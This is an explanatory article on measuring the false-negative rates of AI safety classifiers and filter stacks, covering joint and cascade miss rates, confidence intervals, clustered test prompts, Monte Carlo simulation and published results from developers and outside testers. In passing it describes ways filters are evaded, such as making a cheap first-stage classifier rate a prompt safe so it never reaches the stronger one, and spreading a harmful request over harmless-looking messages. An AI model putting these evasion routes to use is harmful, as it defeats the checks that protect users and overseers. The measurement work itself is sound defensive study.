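# Estimating the false-negative rate of AI safety classifiers and layered content filters

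## What a miss rate is and how layers change it

A safety classifier is a program that sorts content into harmful and harmless. AI developers run classifiers on the prompts sent to a language model and on its responses. Online platforms run them on posts, images and messages. A classifier used to block content is a filter, and large systems usually have several filters, together called a stack. A filter's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through.

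A classifier gives each item a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which an item counts as harmful. A linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier in use, computes its score from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a prompt. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. Harmful items mostly score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces misses and increases false alarms.

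In practice, developers often choose the threshold to meet a target false-alarm rate, and that choice then determines the miss rate. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the filters that Anthropic built for its Claude models, sets one threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

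Anthropic's Fable 5 model is a recent example of this trade-off. The company launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and that the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%. Retraining can improve the trade-off itself, whereas moving a threshold only picks a different point on it, and either can reduce blocks. When Fable 5.2 came out in November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, along with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards were as robust as before. A count of blocks can't confirm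 that statement, which is about misses.

### One table of counts

Suppose a filter processes 1,000,000 exchanges, each made up of a prompt and its response. Of these, 100 are harmful. The filter catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also blocks 1,000 harmless exchanges.

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
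| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Five quantities come out of this table:

- The miss rate is 10 / 100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, 90 / 100, or 90%. It is always 1 minus the miss rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter blocks, 1,000 / 999,900, or about 0.1%.
- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful, 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
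- The false omission rate is the share of passed items that are in fact harmful, 10 / 998,910, or about 1 in 100,000.

The miss rate and the false omission rate describe the same ten exchanges and are easy to confuse. The false omission rate is only 1 in 100,000 allowed exchanges, partly because harmful content is rare. A filter that blocked nothing would have a rate of 1 in 10,000 on the same traffic. It would also be more accurate than the real filter, with 99.99% of its verdicts correct compared with 99.90%.

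A miss rate of 10% is plausible, but it means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 classifiers for language models, reports a miss rate of 9.58% on prompts for PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced classifiers. PolyGuard-8B's false-positive rate was 9.11%, and at that rate the filter in the table would block about 91,000 harmless exchanges instead of 1,000.

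A miss rate also depends on the kind of content being tested. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-8B, a widely used classifier from Meta, missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. The false-block rate was nearly the same in both tests, at 9% and 10%.

Filling in the table requires knowing which exchanges are truly harmful. Anthropic knew this when it tested a classifier of nuclear-weapons content because it used synthetic exchanges whose status was known. The classifier got all the harmless exchanges right and almost 95% of the harmful ones. For live traffic, testers need a reference label, which is a verdict by a person or another model that they agree to treat as correct.

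### Two ways to combine filters

In this example, two filters screen 100 harmful items in turn. Each filter misses 10% of harmful items, and their misses are independent, so an item that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

If either filter can block on its own, an item gets through only when both miss it. The first filter misses 10 items, the second misses 10% of those, and one item is left. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that every layer lets through, is 1%. For k layers with miss rates m₁ to mₖ:

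joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

A third layer with a 10% miss rate would lower the joint miss rate to 0.1%. These figures assume that the filters miss items independently. If two filters miss the same ten items out of 100, their joint miss rate stays at 10%.

In a cascade, a cheap first filter processes everything and escalates only the suspicious items to a second, costlier filter, which makes the final decision. Whatever the first filter clears goes straight through. Of the 100 harmful items, the first stage escalates 90 and the second catches 81 of those, so 19 get through. A miss by either stage is final:

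miss rate of a cascade = 1 − (r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ is the first stage's recall, and r₂ is the second stage's recall on the items that reach it. The same two filters miss 1% or 19% depending on how they are combined.

Layers have the opposite effect on false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless items, again independently, the any-layer-blocks arrangement blocks 19% of them and the cascade blocks 1%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted how often 100 harmless prompts failed to get an answer. The undefended model refused 8%. The figure rose to 26% with either a guard model or a probe on the model's activations, and to 39% with an added instruction that primed the model to refuse. If the guard model and the probe make errors independently, together they would turn away about 40% of harmless prompts, even if the model's own 8% is counted only once.

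A cascade also saves compute. In one system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43, times as much compute as running the second stage on every exchange. Because the first stage only escalates exchanges and never refuses them, its threshold can be very low, and the team set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks. A well-built cascade should therefore miss fewer than 19% of attacks. If the first stage misses 1% and the second misses 10%, the cascade misses 1 − (0.99 × 0.9), or 10.9%.

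A two-stage system that sends a prompt to an expensive classifier only when a cheap one flags it can never catch more than the expensive classifier would catch alone at the same threshold. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some two-stage systems slightly outperformed the expensive classifier by itself. They attribute this to the cheap stage screening out many more would-be false alarms than real catches, which leaves room for a stricter second stage. They also warn that if an attacker can make the cheap classifier confident that a prompt is safe, the prompt never reaches the expensive one.

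### The layers in a deployed stack

Most stacks for language models draw on the same few kinds of layer:

- Model refusal: training teaches the language model itself to decline. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As miss rates, those are 8.5% and 41%.
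- An input classifier examines the prompt.
- An output classifier examines the response, often while the model is still producing it. A variant, the exchange classifier, takes prompt and response together, because a response that calls a chemical a "food flavoring" may look innocent until the prompt shows what the words stand for.
- A probe works on the model's internal activations instead of the text.
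- Review of accounts happens afterwards, when the developer looks for patterns across a user's requests. It can lead to a ban, but it cannot take back an answer that the user already has.

Anthropic also counts access controls among its safeguards, that is, rules about who may use a capability in the first place.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stack that mixes both arrangements. The model may refuse a request. If it answers, a two-tier monitor scans the messages. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that detect biology, chemistry or cybersecurity topics. If any one of them flags the content, a specially trained reasoning model in the second tier compares it with a list of threats and blocks what it rates as high-risk. For higher-risk uses, classifiers on the model's activations can also pause a response midway while a separate check runs. Accounts that cross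 set risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

Both formulas apply here. For illustration, this example assumes that there are two topic classifiers, that every component has a 10% miss rate, and that all misses are independent. Both topic classifiers miss 1% of harmful requests, and the monitor as a whole misses 10.9%. The model fails to refuse 10%, so about 1.1% of harmful requests end in a harmful answer.

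In an outside test whose results OpenAI includes in the card, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. That is a miss rate of 17.1%, well above 1.1%. Some of the gap may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful, since SecureBio decided what counted in its own test, and some may come from layers missing the same requests. The figures also go out of date quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of the successor models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

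### Misses per what?

A miss rate also needs a unit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports its misuse monitor's recall on a deliberately hard test set in three ways. In biology, the monitor missed 12.3% of prompts, 10.3% of the model's outputs and 5.2% "overall". In cybersecurity, the figures were 25.1%, 20.2% and 19.4%.

Other published rates use different units. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy before any filters were applied. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The last two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session contains many exchanges. If a filter flags 0.25% of exchanges at random, about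 5% of 20-exchange sessions will contain a flag.

Counting by user can give a very different miss rate. Suppose the 90 harmful exchanges caught in the table all came from one user who kept trying, and the 10 missed ones came from ten more careful users who made one request each. The miss rate is then 10% by exchange but 91% (10 of 11) by user. Counting by conversation matters when someone spreads a harmful request over several messages that are each harmless alone. A filter can then classify every message correctly and still miss the conversation, which is one reason Fable 5.2's safeguards also monitor usage across requests.

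For a determined attacker, it makes sense to measure the miss rate per campaign, meaning one complete, independent attempt to get past a system, however many queries it takes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in third-party content, averaged per query. If queries were independent, an attacker who sent 1,000 of them would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In the same card, OpenAI scores jailbreaks over a whole budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Measuring per campaign can also favour the defender. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so a single missed response is of little use unless the attacker has a jailbreak that keeps working.

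### Why misses are harder to observe than false alarms

People notice false alarms, but a user who asks for a harmful answer and receives it has no reason to complain. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist at the newsletter Understanding AI recounts a false alarm in which he asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was immediately switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer.

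False alarms are also easy to count. When harmful content is very rare, nearly everything a filter flags is a false alarm, so the flag rate (0.109% in the table) almost equals the false-positive rate (0.100%), and a developer can estimate it from the logs without labelling anything. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues got their 0.05% this way, by running the system on live traffic, whereas their evidence about misses came from over 1,700 hours of people attacking it. The ten misses in the table are among 998,910 passed exchanges, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one. In a cascade, the reviewer has no second score to check either, because the second stage never scored what the first stage cleared. OpenAI added synthetic examples to its GPT-5.6 test set to cover behaviour it had not observed in production, perhaps because the behaviour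 is rare or because the monitors missed it.

There are five views on what can be known about miss rates. One is that a developer can estimate the rate by labelling a sample of traffic, counting the misses and allowing for chance in that count. Another is that a developer can simulate the stack, using uncertain estimates for each layer to compute a range for the joint miss rate. Some researchers extrapolate from the failures seen in testing to failures too rare to appear there. Red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, measure how much effort it takes to find a miss. Sceptics hold that no feasible amount of testing can show that a miss rate is very low, and that developers should accept this limit.

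## Counting misses in a labelled sample

The simplest way to estimate a stack's miss rate is to collect items that experts agree are harmful, run them through the stack and count how many it misses. If it misses 3 of 500, the estimate is 0.6%, and a confidence interval shows how far off that figure could be by chance alone.

An item counts as a miss only when every layer lets it through, so the count estimates the joint miss rate directly. This avoids measuring each layer separately or assuming that layers fail independently. The tester can work out beforehand how many items are needed to support a claim, and anyone who has the two counts can redo the calculation. However, the interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for wrong labels or any difference between the test items and what real users send, which a later section covers.

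Testers usually assemble harmful items instead of looking for them in live traffic. At a prevalence of 0.01%, as in the earlier table of a million exchanges, they would have to label about 3 million exchanges to find 299 harmful ones. Labelling only the exchanges that passed the filter doesn't avoid this problem. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 998,910 passed exchanges and found nothing harmful, up to 0.1% of the passed exchanges, or about 1,000, could still be harmful by the arithmetic below. Since the filter caught 90, its miss rate could be as high as 92%, although the true rate in this example is 10%.

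### When nothing gets through

Suppose a stack has a true miss rate p, and the test items are independent of one another. The stack catches any one item with probability 1 − p, and it catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1%, n is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 items without a miss. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 items, and 0.01% requires 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many items.

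When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, just as ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the upper bound is about 3/n. If there are no misses in 500 items, for example, the upper bound is about 0.6%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983, for trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect.

The 95% describes the method. If many testers used the method on many filters, the true rate would exceed the stated bound in at most 5% of cases. The 95% isn't the probability that a particular filter's true rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe about the filter beforehand.

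The 299 figure is also a minimum. Even a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 items without a miss. For an 80% chance, its true miss rate would have to be about 0.075%. A tester who expects a few misses should plan a larger sample and use a method that allows for them.

### When something gets through

The usual method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. It applies the same reasoning to any number of misses. For 3 misses in 500 items, the tester looks for the true rate at which 3 or fewer misses would have only a 5% chance. The probability of exactly k misses in n items is

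C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Adding this up for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and raising p until the total falls to 0.05, gives p = 1.54%. At that rate a tester would expect nearly 8 misses, and seeing only 3 would be unusual luck. So the 95% upper bound is 1.54%, about two and a half times the observed 0.6%.

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 3 misses in a sample of 500, the interval runs from 0.12% to 1.74%. If the true miss rate were 1.74%, a sample of that size would have about a 2.5% chance of containing 3 or fewer misses. If the rate were 0.12%, it would have about a 2.5% chance of containing 3 or more. With zero misses, the formula in the previous section gives the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.

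Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of a bell-curve approximation. The approximation works badly for rare events. For 3 misses in 500, it gives a lower end below zero, and for 0 in 500 it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the filter never misses.

### How much a clean benchmark is worth

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts that many testers share. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a system with a given harm rate would get through benchmarks of various sizes without a single harmful output. Where every prompt is a request that the system should block, the harm rate is the miss rate. Some of the results, in percent:

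| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | under 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A system that fails on 1% of requests would almost never complete the set without a failure, but at a failure rate of 0.1% it would do so more often than not. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

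Kaur then compared eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate. None has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%, and the largest has 2,100. Kaur uses this result to defend benchmarks, at least for harms that occur at rates around 1%, against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A later section examines Kaur's argument that no benchmark of feasible size is enough for much rarer harms.

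The audit's calculation distinguishes suites only by their number of prompts, as Kaur acknowledges. The 250 prompts counted for XSTest, one of the eight suites, are safe prompts that measure false alarms. SafetyBench, the largest suite, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A run without errors on either suite would not show how often a filter misses harmful requests, however many prompts the suite contained.

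A test can be useful even if it finds a miss. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system's true rate is 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's figures, a clean run on 520 prompts favours 0.5% by nearly 14 to 1. A run with one harmful output still favours 0.5% by about 7 to 1, because a system at 1% would typically produce five. Testers who treat the first miss as a failed test lose much of the information they could have got from it.

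### Comparing two filters

Developers often want to know whether a new filter is better than the old one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts for each of the two systems. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% risk of reporting one when nothing has changed. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new system being worse, needs 4,670 prompts per system. A test on AdvBench would detect the same improvement only 23% of the time, and a test on SafetyBench's 2,100 prompts would detect it 59% of the time.

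The figure of 3,679 prompts per system follows from the expected counts. At that size, the old system should produce about 37 harmful outputs and the new one about 18. Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 7, and the expected gap of 18 is about two and a half times that. With 300 prompts per system, the expected counts are 3 and 1.5, and the new system would produce at least as many harmful outputs as the old one about a third of the time.

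Showing that one filter's miss rate is below a fixed limit takes fewer prompts than comparing two filters, because only one of the two numbers is uncertain. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is 0.5% and a tester wants to show that it is below 1%. About 1,950 prompts give the tester an 80% chance of success, which requires the filter to miss no more than 12 of them. Comparing two filters whose miss rates differ by the same half a percentage point takes about 7,400 prompts in total, because the tester has to collect two counts and both are noisy.

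Kaur's calculation treats the two arms as separate samples, but the total can be lower if both filters are tested on the same prompts. In that case, only the prompts on which the filters disagree help show which is better. In the most favourable case, the better filter catches everything the worse one catches and half of what the worse one misses. About 1,350 shared prompts then give an 80% chance of finding at least five disagreements, all in the better filter's favour. If the filters were equally good, five out of five disagreements would favour that filter by chance only 3% of the time. If the two filters' misses are unrelated, sharing prompts hardly reduces the sample size needed, though it does avoid the work of writing a second set.

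### Prompts that fail together

All these calculations assume that test items are independent, which is rarely true of benchmarks. An author who needs 500 harmful prompts may write 50 templates and ten variations on each. If a filter misses one variation, it will probably miss others from the same template, so the tenth variation adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Their standard correction is the design effect:

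design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and r is the correlation within a family. An r of 0 means that prompts in the same family are as independent as any others, and an r of 1 means that they all pass or all fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 500 prompts in families of 10 with r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 263. A run with no misses would then support an upper bound of roughly 1.1% instead of 0.6%. With families of 25 and the same r, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 147.

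The design effect is a correction to the variance, and it is only approximate when misses are rare. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each family has its own miss rate. Those rates vary from family to family according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers between 0 and 1. The curve has two parameters, a and b, which follow from the average miss rate and the correlation:

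average miss rate = a / (a + b), and r = 1 / (a + b + 1)

With an average of 1% and r = 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the curve extremely lopsided. About two-thirds of families have a miss rate below 0.1%, while roughly one family in 40 has a miss rate above 10%. The average of 1% comes mostly from a few families that the filter handles badly.

This makes it much easier to find no misses by luck. If 300 prompts are independent and the miss rate is 1%, the tester has a 5% chance of finding no misses. If all 300 belong to one family, whose miss rate is drawn at random from the curve, the chance is about 72%, because the tester has most likely picked one of the many families that the filter handles well. Writing another 300 prompts for the same family would lower the chance only to 68%.

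Most real test sets fall between these extremes. For 300 prompts in 30 families of ten, the beta-binomial model gives a 12% chance of a clean result. The design effect reduces the 300 prompts to an effective 158 and gives 20%, so the shortcut is conservative here. Adding families lowers the chance far more than adding variations does, and a tester would need 43 families of ten, or 430 prompts, to get it down to 5%.

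The weak point of both corrections is r. A tester can estimate r from the data if there are enough misses to see whether they cluster. A test with no misses gives no information about r, and that is when the correction matters most. The tester then has to borrow a value, such as one from an earlier version of the filter or from a single layer that misses more, and hope that it carries over.

### Verdicts that change between runs

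Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first appeared December 2025) measured how often this happens in four small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Larsen ran each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times per model, using four temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model chooses words) and five random seeds. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

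Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one verdict over the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest next word, 5% to 12% of prompts changed verdict. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. The judge's inconsistency accounted for at least 9 of one model's 81 changes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that the model should refuse. Verdicts on the 15 self-harm prompts almost never changed.

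These are small models without separate filters, so the percentages may not apply to a large commercial stack. The basic problem still applies, because an output classifier can only classify the response that the model happened to produce on that run.

This affects conclusions about single prompts more than it affects the overall miss rate. A tester who runs each of 1,000 prompts once will get some verdicts wrong, in both directions, but the estimated miss rate will still be right on average. Repeated runs help find prompts that fail occasionally, but they don't replace new prompts, because ten runs of one prompt form a family in which r is probably high.

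It is easy to confuse the number of harmful responses with the number of prompts that produced one, as Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows. Kaur examines the card's report of a test with 328 prompts. For four of them, Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted prompts instead of responses. Readers therefore can't work out from the card the share of responses that were harmful, which is what a user would experience. For one of the four prompts, only about half of the sampled responses were bad.

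### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside organisations often publish percentages without an interval, but readers can usually calculate one if they can find the number of items. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is an example. SecureBio tested the model's safeguards after OpenAI released it to a limited group in June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, which is a miss rate of 34%, and answered 99% of safe ones.

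The number of prompts comes from a separate paper about the benchmark, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which describes 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm and 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. Another 144 prompts are harmless, and a model should answer them. A block by the developer's filter counts as a refusal, so the benchmark tests the whole stack. SecureBio's summary of the Sol result doesn't define "high-risk", but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, uses the term for all 398.

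With 398 prompts, 34% is about 135 misses, and the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 29% to 39%. If SecureBio meant only the 249 catastrophic prompts, the interval would run from 28% to 40%. With either denominator, Sol's safeguards let through at least a quarter of the prompts that SecureBio wanted refused.

The denominator should be no larger than 398, the number of prompts. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, and treating the resulting 3,980 responses as independent would shrink the interval to about 32.5% to 35.5%. The effective sample size may even be below 398, because failures on this benchmark cluster by subject. For the four models that refused most reliably, a single theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the misses, and most of the 52 models in the study answered every prompt in that theme. If the prompts came in themes of 20 with r = 0.1, the 398 prompts would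 be equivalent to about 137 independent ones, and the interval for Sol would widen to roughly 26% to 42%.

Beam refused 64.6% of the same set, 1.4 points less than Sol. That is about six prompts, too small a difference to rank the two models. SecureBio later found a miss rate of 17.1% for GPT-6 Astra. If that test used the same prompts, the fall from Sol's 34% is far too large to be explained by chance. Detecting a halving from 34% takes only about 80 prompts per arm, compared with 3,679 for a halving from 1%.

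These scores can also change for reasons other than chance. Marshall and colleagues reran four models in July 2026, weeks after their first test, with identical prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate was stable. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such changes to developers modifying their safeguards after release. An interval of plus or minus five points can accurately describe the uncertainty in one test at one time, but it can be out of date within weeks.

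### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

A product's miss rate can also be tested against a fixed standard. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, requires AI products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, such as a teenager writing about suicide. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the threshold is high because a miss can be fatal. A product that meets the threshold misses at most 5% of these disclosures.

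In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports a test with 390 mental-health prompts. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. A miss here is a response to one of those 201 that names no hotline, no specific professional and no general medical resource. ChatGPT's miss rate was 23% before the launch and 26% afterwards.

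The later result means about 52 misses out of 201, with a 95% interval for the miss rate from 20% to 33%. A product that just met the 95% standard would miss about 10, so the overall detection rate is clearly below the standard, even after any plausible allowance for clustering.

Passing would have been much harder to prove than failing. To show with 95% confidence that a product's miss rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 prompts with no misses. With 201 prompts, the product can miss at most 4, a score of at least 98%. A product that scored exactly 95% would have nominally met the standard, but its true miss rate could easily be above 5%.

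Common Sense Media also applies the 95% standard separately to five kinds of severe harm, and found that ChatGPT fell short on three of them. Each of these verdicts rests on fewer prompts. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some resource 88% of the time. If there were 25 prompts, that would be 3 misses, and a product with a true rate of 95% would have at least 3 misses about 13% of the time. With 50 prompts and 6 misses, the figure would be about 4%. The gap between 88% and 95% is therefore convincing only if there were around 50 prompts or more.

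The fall from 77% to 74% is weaker evidence still, because it is a net change of about six prompts, and two separate samples of 201 would often differ by more than that by chance. Testers used the same prompts both times, so a better test would count how many results got worse and how many got better. Six worse and none better would be unlikely by chance, but 26 worse and 20 better could easily happen. The share of responses that named a hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%, and the drop was concentrated in a few topics. On depression prompts, the share fell from 63% to 3%. That looks more like a changed rule for particular topics than a general decline, although Common Sense Media notes that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

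In a smaller part of the same assessment, testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. OpenAI's system is supposed to alert the parent in such cases, but it sent no alerts. If 13 accounts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the alert rate would be 21%, so the system would miss at least 79% of such conversations, but the assumption of independence breaks down here.

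OpenAI then said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* adds that, according to the company, a technical problem may also have delayed messages. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its conclusion. The accounts linked for less than three hours all failed for the same reason, so they are closer to one observation than to several. If only six accounts were linked for long enough, the upper bound on the alert rate rises to 39%. If the technical problem affected those six as well, the test measured one outage, regardless of the number of accounts.

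## Simulating a stack's miss rate from uncertain inputs

Some safety targets are too strict to confirm by testing the finished system. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to once in about 114,000 aircraft-years. Nobody can fly test aircraft for that long, so engineers estimate how often each part fails, state how uncertain each estimate is, and calculate what this implies for the whole aircraft.

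Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI want AI developers to adopt the same approach. Filter stacks have a milder version of the aviation problem, since showing a miss rate below 0.01% takes nearly 30,000 harmful items without a miss. Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate, because two experts who both call a risk "significant" may disagree without knowing it.

The usual tool is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Idaho National Laboratory teaches the method to nuclear risk analysts, who use it to estimate how often a reactor core would suffer damage.

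### Two layers, worked by hand

Suppose one team tests layer A on 200 harmful items and it misses 12. Another team tests layer B on a different 200 and it misses 20. Either layer can block an item on its own. The simulation then has five steps, close to those that Mishra (2002), in *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models*, describes for nuclear-waste repositories:

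1. Write the formula for the stack. If the layers miss independently, the joint miss rate is pA × pB, where pA and pB are the miss rates of the two layers.
2. Give each input a distribution that shows which values are plausible. Here pA is probably near 6% and pB near 10%.
3. Draw one value of each and multiply. The first draw might be 7.1% and 9.2%, which gives 0.65%. The second might be 4.8% and 12%, which gives 0.58%.
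4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle result is the median, and cutting off the lowest 250 and the highest 250 leaves the 95% range.
5. Find out which input contributes most to the spread.

The median comes out at about 0.6%, with a 95% range from about 0.3% to 1.2%.

This example is simple enough to check without a computer. When two uncertain numbers are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add up. For a miss rate estimated from x misses in n items, the variance of the logarithm is roughly 1/x − 1/n:

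layer A: 1/12 − 1/200 = 0.078

layer B: 1/20 − 1/200 = 0.045

The total is 0.123 and its square root is 0.35. A 95% range extends 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.69 in each direction on the log scale, which is a factor of 2. The range around 0.6% is therefore 0.3% to 1.2%.

The two teams ran 400 tests in total. To measure a joint miss rate of 0.6% directly with the same precision, they would need about 1,350 items, enough to see about 8 joint misses. With a third layer that also missed 20 of 200, the total would be 600 tests, while direct measurement would take nearly 10,000. Testing the layers separately takes fewer tests only because it assumes that the layers miss independently.

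### Choosing a distribution for each input

The natural choice for a miss rate estimated from a count is the beta distribution, the curve between 0 and 1 that the previous section used for families of prompts. Its two parameters are the number of misses and the number of catches, each plus a half. Layer A's distribution therefore has parameters 12.5 and 188.5, and 95% of it lies between 3.3% and 9.9%.

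The added halves represent what the analyst believed about the miss rate before the test, which is almost nothing. Idaho National Laboratory uses the same half-count to estimate how often equipment fails over time. The amount added hardly changes the estimate when there are 12 misses, but it matters a lot when there are none. For a layer that missed 0 of 200, adding a half to each count gives a median miss rate of 0.11%, while adding 1 to each, which is also common, gives 0.34%.

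Some inputs are estimates with a margin of error rather than counts, such as a statistical model's prediction of the miss rate for a new language. A logit-normal distribution suits these inputs because it puts a bell curve on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so every draw converts back to a rate between 0 and 1. The lognormal distribution puts the bell curve on ln(p) instead. Mishra gives the usual reason for choosing it, which is that the product of many independent quantities tends towards a lognormal shape whatever their own shapes. However, a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so a wide one will occasionally produce a miss rate above 100%.

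When analysts have no data, they ask experts for a range. A uniform distribution treats every value in the range as equally likely, while a triangular distribution treats a best guess as the most likely value. If the range covers several orders of magnitude, Mishra recommends applying either distribution to the logarithm of the value.

The choice matters most for the upper percentiles. Suppose an expert puts a layer's miss rate at "1%, somewhere between 0.1% and 10%". Four analysts could turn that into four distributions with the same median:

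| Reading of the range | Distribution | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm limits, values near 1% likeliest | Log-triangular | 1% | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Firm limits, no value favoured | Log-uniform | 1% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| 90% sure that the rate is inside | Logit-normal | 1% | 10% | 23% |
| 90% sure that the rate is inside | Lognormal | 1% | 10% | 26% |

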